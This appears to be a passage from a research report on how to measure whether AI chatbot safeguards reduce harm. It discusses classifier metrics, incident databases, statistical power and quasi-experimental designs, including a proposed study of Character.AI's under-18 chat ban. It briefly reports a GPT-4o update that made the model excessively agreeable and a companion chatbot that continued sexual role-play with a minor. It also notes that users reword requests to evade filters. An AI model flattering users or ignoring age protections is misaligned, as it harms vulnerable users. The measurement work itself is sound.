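Outside the company, publicity has a similar effect. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

Suppose a company launches a filter after a widely reported death. Over the next year, the filter halves the harm per use, the number of users doubles, and families and journalists become three times as likely to report a case. Recorded incidents triple (2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3) even though the filter worked.

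### A false fall and how to correct it

In an invented example, a chatbot has a million conversations a week, and 1,000 of them involve a real risk of self-harm. The company replaces its classifier with one that detects 70% of the real cases instead of 80%, but wrongly flags 0.05% of the other conversations instead of 0.1%. The users don't change.

| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
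| Real cases flagged | 800 | 700 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999 | 500 |
| Total flagged | 1,799 | 1,200 |
| Real cases that exist | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The number of flagged conversations falls by 33%. Most of the drop comes from false alarms, which heavily affect the count because harmless conversations outnumber real cases by 999 to 1. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its figures on suicidal conversations. It has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and it warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

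The simplest fix is to run one version of the classifier over conversations from both periods. The old classifier would flag 1,799 conversations in each period, so the false drop would disappear. But this doesn't help if users have started rewording their requests, because a fixed classifier will miss more cases in the second period than in the first. People therefore need to label a sample from each period. It's best to mix the two samples and hide the dates, so that a gradual change in the labellers' standards isn't mistaken for a change in the users.

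Let f be the share of conversations flagged, s the share of real cases that the classifier detects, and e the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The true share of real cases is

p = (f − e) / (s − e)

For the old classifier, this is (0.0018 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001), or 0.1%. The new one gives (0.0012 − 0.0005) / (0.7 − 0.0005), which is also 0.1%.

Estimating s is much harder than estimating e. Labeling only the flagged conversations can remove the false alarms, but it still leaves 800 cases before and 700 after, which wrongly suggests a 12.5% fall. The missed cases are scattered among nearly a million unflagged conversations, at a rate of about two in 10,000 for the old classifier. Researchers can find them by labeling fewer conversations if they sample heavily from those that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

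Human labels have errors too. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each chose between two labels by coin flip would agree 50% of the time.

Another solution is to have someone other than the provider do the measuring. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that some protections held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play, while others failed and some got worse after the launch. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert.

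OpenAI disputes the result. It told reporters that linking accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the safeguard was on. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that draws on Reuters, also reports Common Sense Media's reply that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever triggered an alert. An advantage of outside tests is that a company can't change their counts by retuning its own classifier, but outsiders often have to guess when a safeguard is active. OpenAI could make this dispute easy to settle by publishing the activation time for each test account.

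### Where outcome data come from

Researchers have several places to look for harm, and each leaves out different people.

| Source | What it is good for | What it misses | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider statistics | Replies and behaviour on the service | Everything after the chat ends | Users or conversations |
| Incident databases | Details of serious cases | Cases that no journalist covers | Use of the system in the same period |
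| Self-reports | Unexpected kinds of harm | People who don't recognise the harm or don't know where to report it | Nothing suitable, unless the survey samples users at random |
| Public posts | Sudden changes in complaints or mood | People who don't post | Posts by the same accounts |
| Health and police records | Injuries, hospital admissions and losses | Untreated or unreported cases, and often the chatbot's role | Population or registered patients |

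#### Provider statistics

OpenAI measured its October 2025 update in three ways. The table gives the reduction in unsatisfactory replies according to each.

| Subject of conversation | Live conversations | Automated test | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 94% | 42% |

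The middle column is calculated from the test scores. For psychosis and mania, satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory ones fell from 73% to 8%. The columns disagree partly because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test used the previous version of GPT-5. The tests also used conversations chosen for their difficulty. Even so, a reader who saw only one column could conclude that the update had removed either nine-tenths of the bad replies about psychosis or only four-tenths, depending on the column.

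The live figures include at most 24 days of data from after the update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October, and the company published its results on 27 October.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure measures how many people might need the safeguard. A fall in that share could mean that fewer users were suicidal, or that suicidal users had left or had learned which words to avoid.

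Provider statistics can also lack a counterfactual. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网, the user paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, and the company presented this as a sign that its measures work. But many of these conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. If users also pause or stop in that time in 40% of equally long conversations without a reminder, the reminder accounts for less than 10 percentage points. OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing these users with a holdout group that gets no reminders.

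#### Incident databases

Incident databases mostly collect news reports. To see what could be learned from them about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues looked for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The number of harmful conversations implied by these entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025.

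Nearly all of that jump came from two entries. One was an assessment of chatbot characters that promote harm. The other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the database recorded the publication of that statistic as a surge in harm. A similar database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

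Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the database counts as a lower limit and estimate the true numbers by combining ChatGPT's user numbers, its market share, the American share of its users and OpenAI's 0.15% figure.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
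| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | −44% |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, which is why it matters to divide by exposure. But the table is weak evidence that safeguards worked. The researchers had no direct count of harmful responses, so they multiplied the number of conversations by failure rates for successive ChatGPT models, taken from OpenAI's results on difficult conversations. Dividing by the number of conversations just gives those failure rates back. OpenAI says error rates on its difficult tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so the true number of harmful responses is probably well below 4 million.

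Yearly totals also can't show whether harm fell before or after a change in October. And the method works poorly for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

Researchers also need to choose the denominator of a harm rate carefully, because the safeguard can change it. If a strict filter drives away the users most at risk, injuries per remaining user will fall even though nobody is safer. It is better to follow everyone who used the service in the month before the safeguard launched, including those who later leave.

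#### Self-reports and public posts

The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in about half of those. Four accounts described a suicide.

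The accounts describe harms including job loss, hospital admission and the end of relationships. They can't show how common these harms are, because everyone who filled in the form had harm to report, and nobody verified the accounts. The answers also depend on who is writing. The share mentioning social isolation differed by 54 percentage points between the people affected and those who knew them. Relatives more often reported that someone had lost insight into their condition, which people in that state may not notice. The accounts of all four suicides were necessarily second-hand.

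Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, but also that chatbot use was growing anyway. The survey's dates may also explain part of the pattern, because someone harmed in December had only a few weeks to recognise the problem and find the form before it closed. Monthly reports would therefore probably have fallen in the autumn even if the harm had continued at the same rate, and a reader could have wrongly credited the drop to OpenAI's October update.

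Public posts reveal problems faster. Within days of a GPT-4o update, users complained online that the model was overly agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue for a permanent system in which people report problems with a particular AI product. Their proposal is based on the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which officials investigate if a condition is reported more often than expected. People mostly post on social media about problems they find worth sharing, and a formal system might catch the duller ones. It would still be a poor way to measure a safeguard's effect, because launching the safeguard can change how willing people are to report problems. The studies of distress on Reddit face the same difficulty, since a disruption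 also changes who posts.

#### Health and police records

Hospitals record many injuries that never reach a news site or an online form, but they often don't know whether a chatbot was involved. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

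A case counts only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and a member of staff wrote it down, so 38 in 54,000 shouldn't be read as a rate. Such notes became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff and thinks that many more cases went unnoticed. The researchers also stress that they haven't shown that chatbots caused the deterioration. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), which logs the study in the OECD's database, nevertheless describes chatbot use as having directly led to worse illness and suicides.

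The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that clinicians consider asking patients which AI models they use, how often and for what. This would improve the records, but if hospitals began asking in the same month that a company launched a safeguard, the number of recorded chatbot-related cases would jump.

Counting all hospital admissions for self-harm is more reliable than counting only those linked to chatbots, because hospitals record admissions whether or not anyone asks about chatbots. For the same reason, total reported fraud losses are a more reliable measure than the number of frauds that police link to AI. But these totals include a lot of harm unrelated to chatbots, which makes a safeguard's effect hard to detect.

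### How many events a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance threshold.

Suppose two equally large groups of users differ only in that one has a safeguard. The untreated group is expected to have n injuries, and the safeguard reduces injuries by a fraction r, so the treated group is expected to have n(1 − r). For rare, independent events, the variance of a count equals its expected value. The expected difference between the groups is therefore rn, with a standard error of √(n + n(1 − r)), or √(n(2 − r)). To have 80% power, the difference must be 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are for the 5% threshold and 0.84 for the power. Solving for n gives

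n = 2.8² × (2 − r) / r²

For a safeguard that prevents 20% of injuries, n is 7.84 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 350. If there are 10 injuries per 100,000 user-months (one person using the service for one month), the untreated group needs 3.5 million user-months to reach 350 injuries, and the treated group must be just as large. A chatbot with 7 million monthly users could supply both groups in one month if half of its users went without the safeguard and researchers could find out who was injured.

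Hospital totals dilute the safeguard's effect. If the chatbot plays a part in only a tenth of all injuries, and the safeguard prevents a fifth of those, total injuries fall by 2%. The formula then gives 7.84 × 1.98 / 0.0004, or about 39,000 injuries in the untreated group. An effect one-tenth the size needs roughly a hundred times as much data, because r is squared. At the same injury rate, a country of 5 million people has 500 injuries a month. Comparing it with an equally large country would take six and a half years, and the company would have replaced the safeguard many times by then.

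These numbers also understate how many injuries a study needs. Difference-in-differences compares four counts instead of two, so with equal periods before and after the change, detecting a 20% effect takes about 745 injuries per group in each period. Holidays, local events and copycat injuries make injuries cluster, which raises the requirement further.

A study that is too small can miss a safeguard's effect or exaggerate it. Suppose a safeguard reduces the expected number of injuries from 100 to 80. A study comparing these counts has about 32% power, so it would miss the 20% reduction about two times in three, and a null result would be a poor reason to drop the safeguard. To be significant, the measured reduction would have to be about 26 injuries or more, which overstates the true reduction of 20.

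The best way to gain statistical power is usually to study people at higher risk. If users who had shown signs of suicidal intent before the launch injure themselves at 100 times the ordinary rate, researchers need only 35,000 user-months of data to observe 350 injuries. The chatbot may also contribute to a larger share of these users' injuries, which reduces dilution. But researchers must select these users the same way in both groups, or a change in the classifier will again look like a change in harm.

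### Harms that have not happened

Some safeguards are meant to prevent disasters that nobody has yet caused with a chatbot, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Researchers can't detect a fall in the number of these disasters because it was already zero.

A few years without an attack also provide very little evidence about the risk. If attacks occur at random at a rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ). At one attack a year, that chance is 5%, so three years without an attack can barely rule out a rate of one a year. If the risk is 1% a year and a safeguard halves it, the formula above implies that detecting the difference would require 47 attacks in the untreated group, which would take 4,700 years.

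*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example of false reassurance. The shuttle completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth, and the earlier successes contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. Nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Researchers can instead measure intermediate outcomes, which are steps that come before the harm. For a biological attack, these include how often people seek dangerous help, how often they get a usable answer, how long skilled testers need to get past the filter, and how much further novices get in a laboratory with the chatbot than without it. A simple model connects the steps:

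expected attacks = attempts × (share helped × success rate with help + share not helped × success rate without help)

In an invented example, 100 people try to build a weapon. Those who get help from a chatbot succeed 2% of the time and the others 0.5%. A safeguard cuts the share who get help from 50% to 10%. Expected attacks fall from 1.25 to 0.65, or by 48%, although the number of people who get help falls by 80%. Researchers can measure the share who get help fairly well by testing the chatbot, but they can only guess at the success rates. The result depends heavily on those rates, and if help made no difference to success, the safeguard would prevent no attacks.

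An intermediate outcome is a good substitute for the final harm only if changing it also changes the harm. A safeguard can improve the intermediate outcome without reducing harm if people switch to downloaded models. The measure must also capture what its name suggests. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general abilities.

### Acting before the evidence

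If the worst harms can't be counted in advance, governments shouldn't require a count before acting. California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, arguing that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. That same year, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse.

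Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. It also gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, since documenting one may expose them to lawsuits. They compare the demand for more proof to arguments that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once used to delay regulation.

Their most useful distinction is between rules that limit what developers may do with their systems and rules about how developers work, such as duties to assess risks, monitor deployed models and report incidents. They argue that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner, because those duties produce the missing evidence. This argument is persuasive for cheap requirements but less so for ones that would cost a lot or expose users' private conversations. By itself, it doesn't show how much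 expense or loss of privacy is acceptable.

After his veto, Newsom commissioned a report that took a broader view of evidence than he had. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept modelling, historical comparison and adversarial testing alongside observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. Several people worked on both this report and the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both want governments to require more information from companies.

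The nuclear comparison supports acting on a prediction when the theory behind it is good, as it is when physicists calculate the force of an explosion. Nobody can calculate how many people will give up on a plan because a chatbot refused to help, or how many distressed users a refusal will drive away. For safeguards against common harms such as self-harm and fraud, that uncertainty is a strong reason to measure the effects even after deciding to act, since the argument for precaution would justify a useless filter as readily as a good one. Replika's makers could also have looked for the distress caused by removing erotic role-play.

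Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm from deployed AI, partly because even well-designed safety policies will miss some of it. Such a system is most useful if it starts before the safeguard does. A company that launches a filter on weak evidence can improve the filter later, but it can't go back and record how much harm occurred before the launch.

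## Choosing a design for refusals, age limits, filters and account bans

The right design for studying a safeguard depends mostly on how the safeguard is applied to people. Researchers can study a filter that acts above a certain score by comparing cases just above and just below that score, and a block in one country by comparing that country with others. The table lists a suggested design for each of six kinds of safeguard.

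| Safeguard | Source of variation and design | Comparison group | Best available outcome | Likeliest flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Release date of the model; difference-in-differences | Apps still on the old model, or topics that the new refusals don't cover | What people do after a refusal, on any service | The release changes much else |
| Separate filter | Cut-off score or staggered release; regression discontinuity or difference-in-differences | Messages just below the cut-off, or regions still waiting | Later high-risk messages from the same users, counted with one fixed classifier and checked by people | Users reword their messages |
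| Age limit | Age and start date; difference-in-differences | Users slightly over the limit | Sleep, hospital visits, total time on companion apps | False ages |
| Account ban | Cut-off score or choice of reviewer; regression discontinuity or instrumental variable | People who narrowly escaped a ban | Victims' reports about the person, on any service | Return under a new account |
| Paywall or identity check | Start date; difference-in-differences | Users who had already paid or proved their identity | Harm by everyone who used the feature beforehand | The mix of users changes |
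| Country block | Place and date; synthetic control | A weighted mix of unblocked countries | National police or hospital records | VPNs, and only one treated country |

Separate filters are the easiest to study because a company can change them without releasing a new model. Trained refusals are harder because they change along with the rest of the model. Some businesses that build apps on a company's model keep using the old version for a while after a release, so their users can serve as a comparison group. But each business chooses when to switch, perhaps because of a run of complaints, and this could bias the comparison.

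An age limit can involve a cut-off score as well as a cut-off age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the stated age and the times of day the person is active. Accounts it classifies as under 18 get extra protection from violent role-play, depictions of self-harm and similar content. If OpenAI applies a fixed threshold to the estimate, researchers could compare accounts on either side of it.

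The borderline accounts would belong to both teenagers and adults, which dilutes the measured effect. If 30% of them belong to teenagers, and the protections lower the rate of some harm by 10 percentage points among teenagers and not at all among adults, the measured effect is 3 points. Researchers would also have to use each account's first age estimate, because the protections can change how someone uses ChatGPT, which can change later estimates.

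Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can restore full access with a selfie. Researchers should keep all these adults in one group, whether or not they take the selfie, because people who won't show their face to a verification company may differ in other ways. Likewise, a study of the paywall on Grok's image tool would need to follow everyone who had made images before the paywall took effect.

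A block can also affect one type of device instead of one country. Do and colleagues list the companion app SpicyChat, whose iPhone version disappeared from Apple's App Store and later stopped working for people who had already installed it, while the web version kept working. People who used SpicyChat on other devices would make a good comparison group, since they live in the same countries and read the same news. But iPhone users could open the website instead, so the block may have only inconvenienced them.

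### Safeguards that arrive with a new model

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was "muted" and "emotionless", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). People could have been upset that week by losing a familiar model or by the new model itself. OpenAI also made several changes at once with ChatGPT for Teens, which launched with stronger protections, features to promote healthy use and extra controls for parents.

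Comparing a refused topic with one that is still allowed can help a little. In an invented example, scammers use a chatbot to defraud 1,000 people a month with fake bank emails and 500 with fake romances. A new model writes more convincingly but refuses to write the bank emails. Scammers then defraud 800 people a month with bank emails and 600 with romances, a 20% rise in romance fraud. If better writing would have raised bank email fraud by the same 20%, there would have been 1,200 victims a month without the refusals, so the refusals protected 400 people a month.

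But the extra 100 romance victims may have been deceived by scammers who had given up on bank emails. In that case better writing had no effect, and the refusals protected 200 people but led to 100 others being scammed, a net gain of 100. The figures fit both explanations, but one implies four times the benefit of the other. Comparing topics that attract different people is safer. Someone who can't get a fake bank email may well try a fake romance, but a scammer is unlikely to switch to asking about eating disorders.

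A company could separate the effect of a new filter from that of a new model by releasing them a few weeks apart. For trained refusals, it would have to train two versions of the new model, one with the extra refusals and one without, and release them in different regions. That costs more, and it would be hard to justify for refusals of obviously dangerous requests. Replaying old conversations with both versions is cheaper and exposes nobody to the version without the extra refusals, but it only compares the models' replies, not their real-world effects.

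### When everyone gets the safeguard at once

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, and teenagers in Singapore had it from 19 August, according to Koh's *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (2026). The one-day gap may just be the time difference. If the rest of the world got it as quickly, no country's teenagers went without it long enough to serve as a comparison group.

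Staggered releases are more useful. Chowdhury's proposal, *Evaluating Generative AI Through Quasi-Experimental Design*, recommends using them to evaluate generative AI. (A quasi-experiment estimates an effect without random assignment.) In her hypothetical example, a social network lacks the computing capacity to introduce an AI moderator everywhere, so it starts with some regions. Researchers record complaints, rule violations and user satisfaction in all regions before and after the launch, then apply difference-in-differences. They match regions on characteristics such as the number of users and how strictly the network enforced its rules in the past.

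Chowdhury expects such a study to give strong evidence of the direction of an effect without settling its cause. That seems right if the launch schedule depends on computing capacity, which has little to do with how dangerous a region is. If the company began with its most troubled regions, the evidence would be weaker than she expects. Her example also measures mostly what happens on the service, so researchers would need police or hospital records to learn much about harm.

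OpenAI's age prediction came close to her example. The company began rolling it out on 20 January 2026 and said the European Union would get it within weeks, with the delay due to regional requirements. During those weeks, young Europeans could serve as a comparison group. Teenagers who gave their real age already had the extra protections everywhere, so the comparison would measure the effect on teenagers who had passed as adults and on adults whom the software took for teenagers. A few weeks is long enough to see whether these users leave or change what they ask about, but much too short to count injuries.

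If a safeguard launches in every country at once, researchers can compare places where many people used the chatbot with places where few did, much as the study of Germany's hate speech law compared towns with many and few AfD followers. A filter should have a larger effect in a town where a third of teenagers use the chatbot than in one where a tenth do. However, towns with many users may also differ in income, age and other factors that affect how harm changes over time.

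### State laws with different start dates

American states have begun to regulate AI developers at different times, but this probably isn't a staggered adoption like Facebook's spread from college to college. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027.

According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Californian and New York laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company that writes a framework for California will normally apply it to the model that everyone uses, so a Texan gets the same protection as a Californian.

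Suppose chatbots contribute to 100 injuries a month in California and 100 in Texas. California's law leads a company to add a filter for all its users, and injuries fall to 90 a month in both states. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in Texas from the change in California, so the estimated effect is −10 − (−10) = 0, even though the law prevented 10 injuries a month in each state.

The laws could also create a false difference between states because they require incident reports, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If reporting improves more in those states than elsewhere, recorded incidents will rise there even if harm doesn't. New York's law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so comparing companies on either side of that threshold, instead of comparing states, would avoid the first problem. But there are probably too few AI developers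 near the threshold for a regression discontinuity.

A state law is useful to researchers when companies obey it only in that state. Pornhub blocked visitors from individual states, which made the study of age checks possible. Chatbot companies might respond the same way to state age-verification laws, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes as a patchwork. The center wants the states to agree on one approach, preferably at the federal level, though it acknowledges that experiments across several states could be useful. Uniform rules would be simpler for companies to follow, but they would leave researchers no state for comparison.

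Before collecting data on harm, researchers can check with little effort whether a law has created a natural experiment. They could open test accounts in several states and send a chatbot the same messages from each. If it responds the same way in every state, comparing the states won't reveal the law's effect.

### A proposed study of Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters that other users have created, removed open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 but kept it for adults. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups before and after the change. The study described here is a proposal.

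| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI introduces measures against sexual conversations with minors |
| 29 October 2025 | It announces the ban, with a limit of two hours of chat a day until then |
| 24 November 2025 | It starts removing open-ended chat, first in the United States |
| 25 November 2025 | Official date of the ban |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI starts rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT |

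eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* describes the 2024 measures. Fortune (2025) reported that the two-hour limit would shrink as the ban approached. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* gives 24 November as the start of the removal, while the Australian regulator eSafety gives the official date. Under-18s kept some features and gained Stories, in which they choose between fixed options in an illustrated plot. They could also reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The study would therefore measure the effect of replacing open-ended chat with more limited features, not of losing the app.

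#### Whom to compare, and when

In a cut-off design for an age limit, the younger group must be far enough from their 18th birthdays to stay locked out of open-ended chat for the whole study. Comparing users one day under 18 with users one day over would be the purest version of this design, but it would be useless here because the younger users would lose access for only a day.

A study could compare people born between March and August 2008 with people born in the same months of 2007. The younger group were all 17 when the ban began and stayed 17 until at least March 2026, while the older group had all turned 18 by the end of August 2025. The study would compare the eight weeks from 3 September to 28 October with the eight weeks from 25 November to 19 January. It would include only people who used Character.AI in the first period, and researchers would keep following those who later left.

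The first period has to end before the two-hour limit begins. Suppose a 17-year-old chats for four hours a day in October, two hours a day while the limit applies, and not at all after the ban. A study that used November as its baseline would record a fall of two hours a day instead of four. The second period ends on 19 January because the next day ChatGPT started using age prediction, which also treats 17-year-olds differently from 18-year-olds.

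The two-hour limit also provides a useful test because it immediately affected people who chatted for longer than that. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) mentions reports of teenagers using the app for up to seven hours a day. If long chats were reducing teenagers' sleep, the heaviest users should already have slept more in November, before lighter users lost any chat time. The end of November may be less clear for the heaviest users, because Particle.news' *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided 'Stories' Experience* mentions brief grace periods for some of them.

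#### Other things that change at 18

In the United States, most of the older group had left school that summer, and many had started college or a job. Even without a ban, their sleep could change differently over the winter from the younger group's. To allow for this, researchers could make the same comparison in an earlier year and subtract that year's difference between the groups. The winter of 2023–24 is a better choice than 2024–25, because Character.AI introduced its measures against sexual conversations with minors in October 2024.

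The figures below are invented. They show the share of weeknights on which people slept for less than six hours.

| | September–October | November–January | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 17, 2025–26 | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Aged 18, 2025–26 | 34% | 33% | −1 |
| Aged 17, 2023–24 | 30% | 29% | −1 |
| Aged 18, 2023–24 | 34% | 35% | +1 |

In the winter of the ban, the younger group improved by 4 points relative to the older one. Two years earlier, it improved by 2 points without a ban. The estimated effect is

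[−5 − (−1)] − [−1 − (+1)] = −4 − (−2) = −2 points

This assumes that leaving school affected sleep in the same way in both winters. Researchers could test the assumption by comparing 18-year-olds with 19-year-olds, whom the ban didn't affect. If that comparison also gave −2, the result for the ban would look much less convincing.

Character.AI also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and moved to cheaper models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reporting. These changes cancel out if they affected minors and adults equally, so a trend that affected only minors is more worrying. Dataconomy reports that the number of under-18 users fell noticeably after the company's earlier safeguards, so the teenagers who remained in September 2025 may have been unusually attached to their characters.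 Researchers should check whether the two age groups were already diverging in the spring and summer.

#### Outcomes

Researchers can get ideas for what to measure from what teenagers write about the app. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. The posts described lost sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships. Namvarpour and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "addict" and "unhealthy", so the sample can't show how common these problems are.

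Sleep would make a good main outcome. Schoolwork is unsuitable because most of the older group had left school. The ban is already a year old, so researchers can't expect people to remember accurately how they slept before it. They would have to ask for sleep records that phones and watches had already stored, and people who keep such records may not be typical. Finding enough records from 2023 could be especially difficult.

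Hospital visits for self-harm matter more than sleep, but they are rare. With 200,000 users in each age group and 10 visits per 100,000 users a month, there would be only about 37 visits per group in eight weeks, too few to detect even a fairly large effect. The study should still report them, mainly to look for a large increase. It should also measure total time on companion apps, including those of other companies.

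Some of this requires Character.AI's logs. The company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to arrange a sale, so researchers may have to negotiate with a new owner.

#### False ages and other apps

Users enter their own date of birth and can easily give a false one, according to the Welsh government's education site Hwb. Character.AI announced new age checks together with the ban, but it checked existing children's accounts and not new adult ones, according to *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* by the campaign group ParentsTogether. At first, the company also judged people's ages by the type of character they chose to chat with, according to EMARKETER. An adult who liked characters popular with children could therefore end up in the under-18 group.

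Researchers should sort people by their true date of birth, from a source such as health records, not the age they gave the app. Teenagers who lied then stay in the younger group, and the estimate of −2 points is the effect of the ban in practice, including evasion. To find the effect on people who lost open-ended chat, researchers can divide that estimate by the difference between the two groups in the share who lost it. If 60% of the younger group lost it, and 5% of the older group did by mistake, the effect is −2 / 0.55, or about −3.6 points.

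The smaller figure is the right one for judging the policy as it was carried out. The larger one helps to judge whether stricter age checks would be worthwhile, but it would be an overestimate if news of the ban also led parents to confiscate phones at night.

Moving to another app doesn't bias the estimated effect on sleep, because someone who talks to a different chatbot until two in the morning still sleeps badly, but it does change how to interpret the result. If teenagers spend 60 fewer minutes a day on Character.AI and 45 more on other companion apps, a small effect on sleep shows only that chatting for 15 fewer minutes a day does little. The other apps may also be worse. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one user said a companion chatbot continued sexual role-play after they told it they were underage.

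#### Results for and against the ban

The ban would look successful if total time on companion apps fell, sleep improved, and hospital visits didn't rise. The evidence would be stronger if the heaviest users improved first, in November, and if the comparison of 18- and 19-year-olds showed no effect.

If time on Character.AI fell but total time on companion apps didn't, the ban would mostly have moved the activity to other companion apps. If total time fell a lot and a precise estimate showed no change in sleep, that would seriously weaken the theory that these chats keep teenagers awake, although the ban might still protect them from sexual content. A lasting rise in self-harm would be the strongest evidence against the ban.

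Such a rise is plausible. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* reports that some users described age restrictions as losing a way of coping, and wanted time to adjust and something to replace it. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the time limits were better than an abrupt stop but that a more gradual withdrawal would be safer. If distress rose for two weeks and then fell below its old level, that would be evidence that the age limit helped but was introduced too quickly. Researchers should therefore report the first weeks separately, as well as the eight-week average.

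The result would apply to people close to 18. Character.AI had accepted users from age 13, or 16 in the European Union, and a 13-year-old might gain more from the ban than a 17-year-old, or miss the characters more.

### A proposed study of account bans

A second proposal concerns a company that bans every account with a fraud score of 0.90 or more. Researchers would compare how many of the people behind accounts just above and just below that cut-off went on to defraud someone with the chatbot's help. The main threat to this comparison is that banned people can open new accounts.

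Suppose there are 1,000 people on each side of the cut-off, and 200 of those just below it commit fraud within three months. The company closes all the accounts above it, but 120 of their owners return under new names and commit fraud. The measured effect of the bans then depends on whether the company counts fraud by original account or by person.

| Method of counting | Fraudsters below | Fraudsters above | Apparent reduction |
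|---|---|---|---|
| By original account | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| By person, recognising half of those who return | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| By person, recognising everyone | 200 | 120 | 40% |

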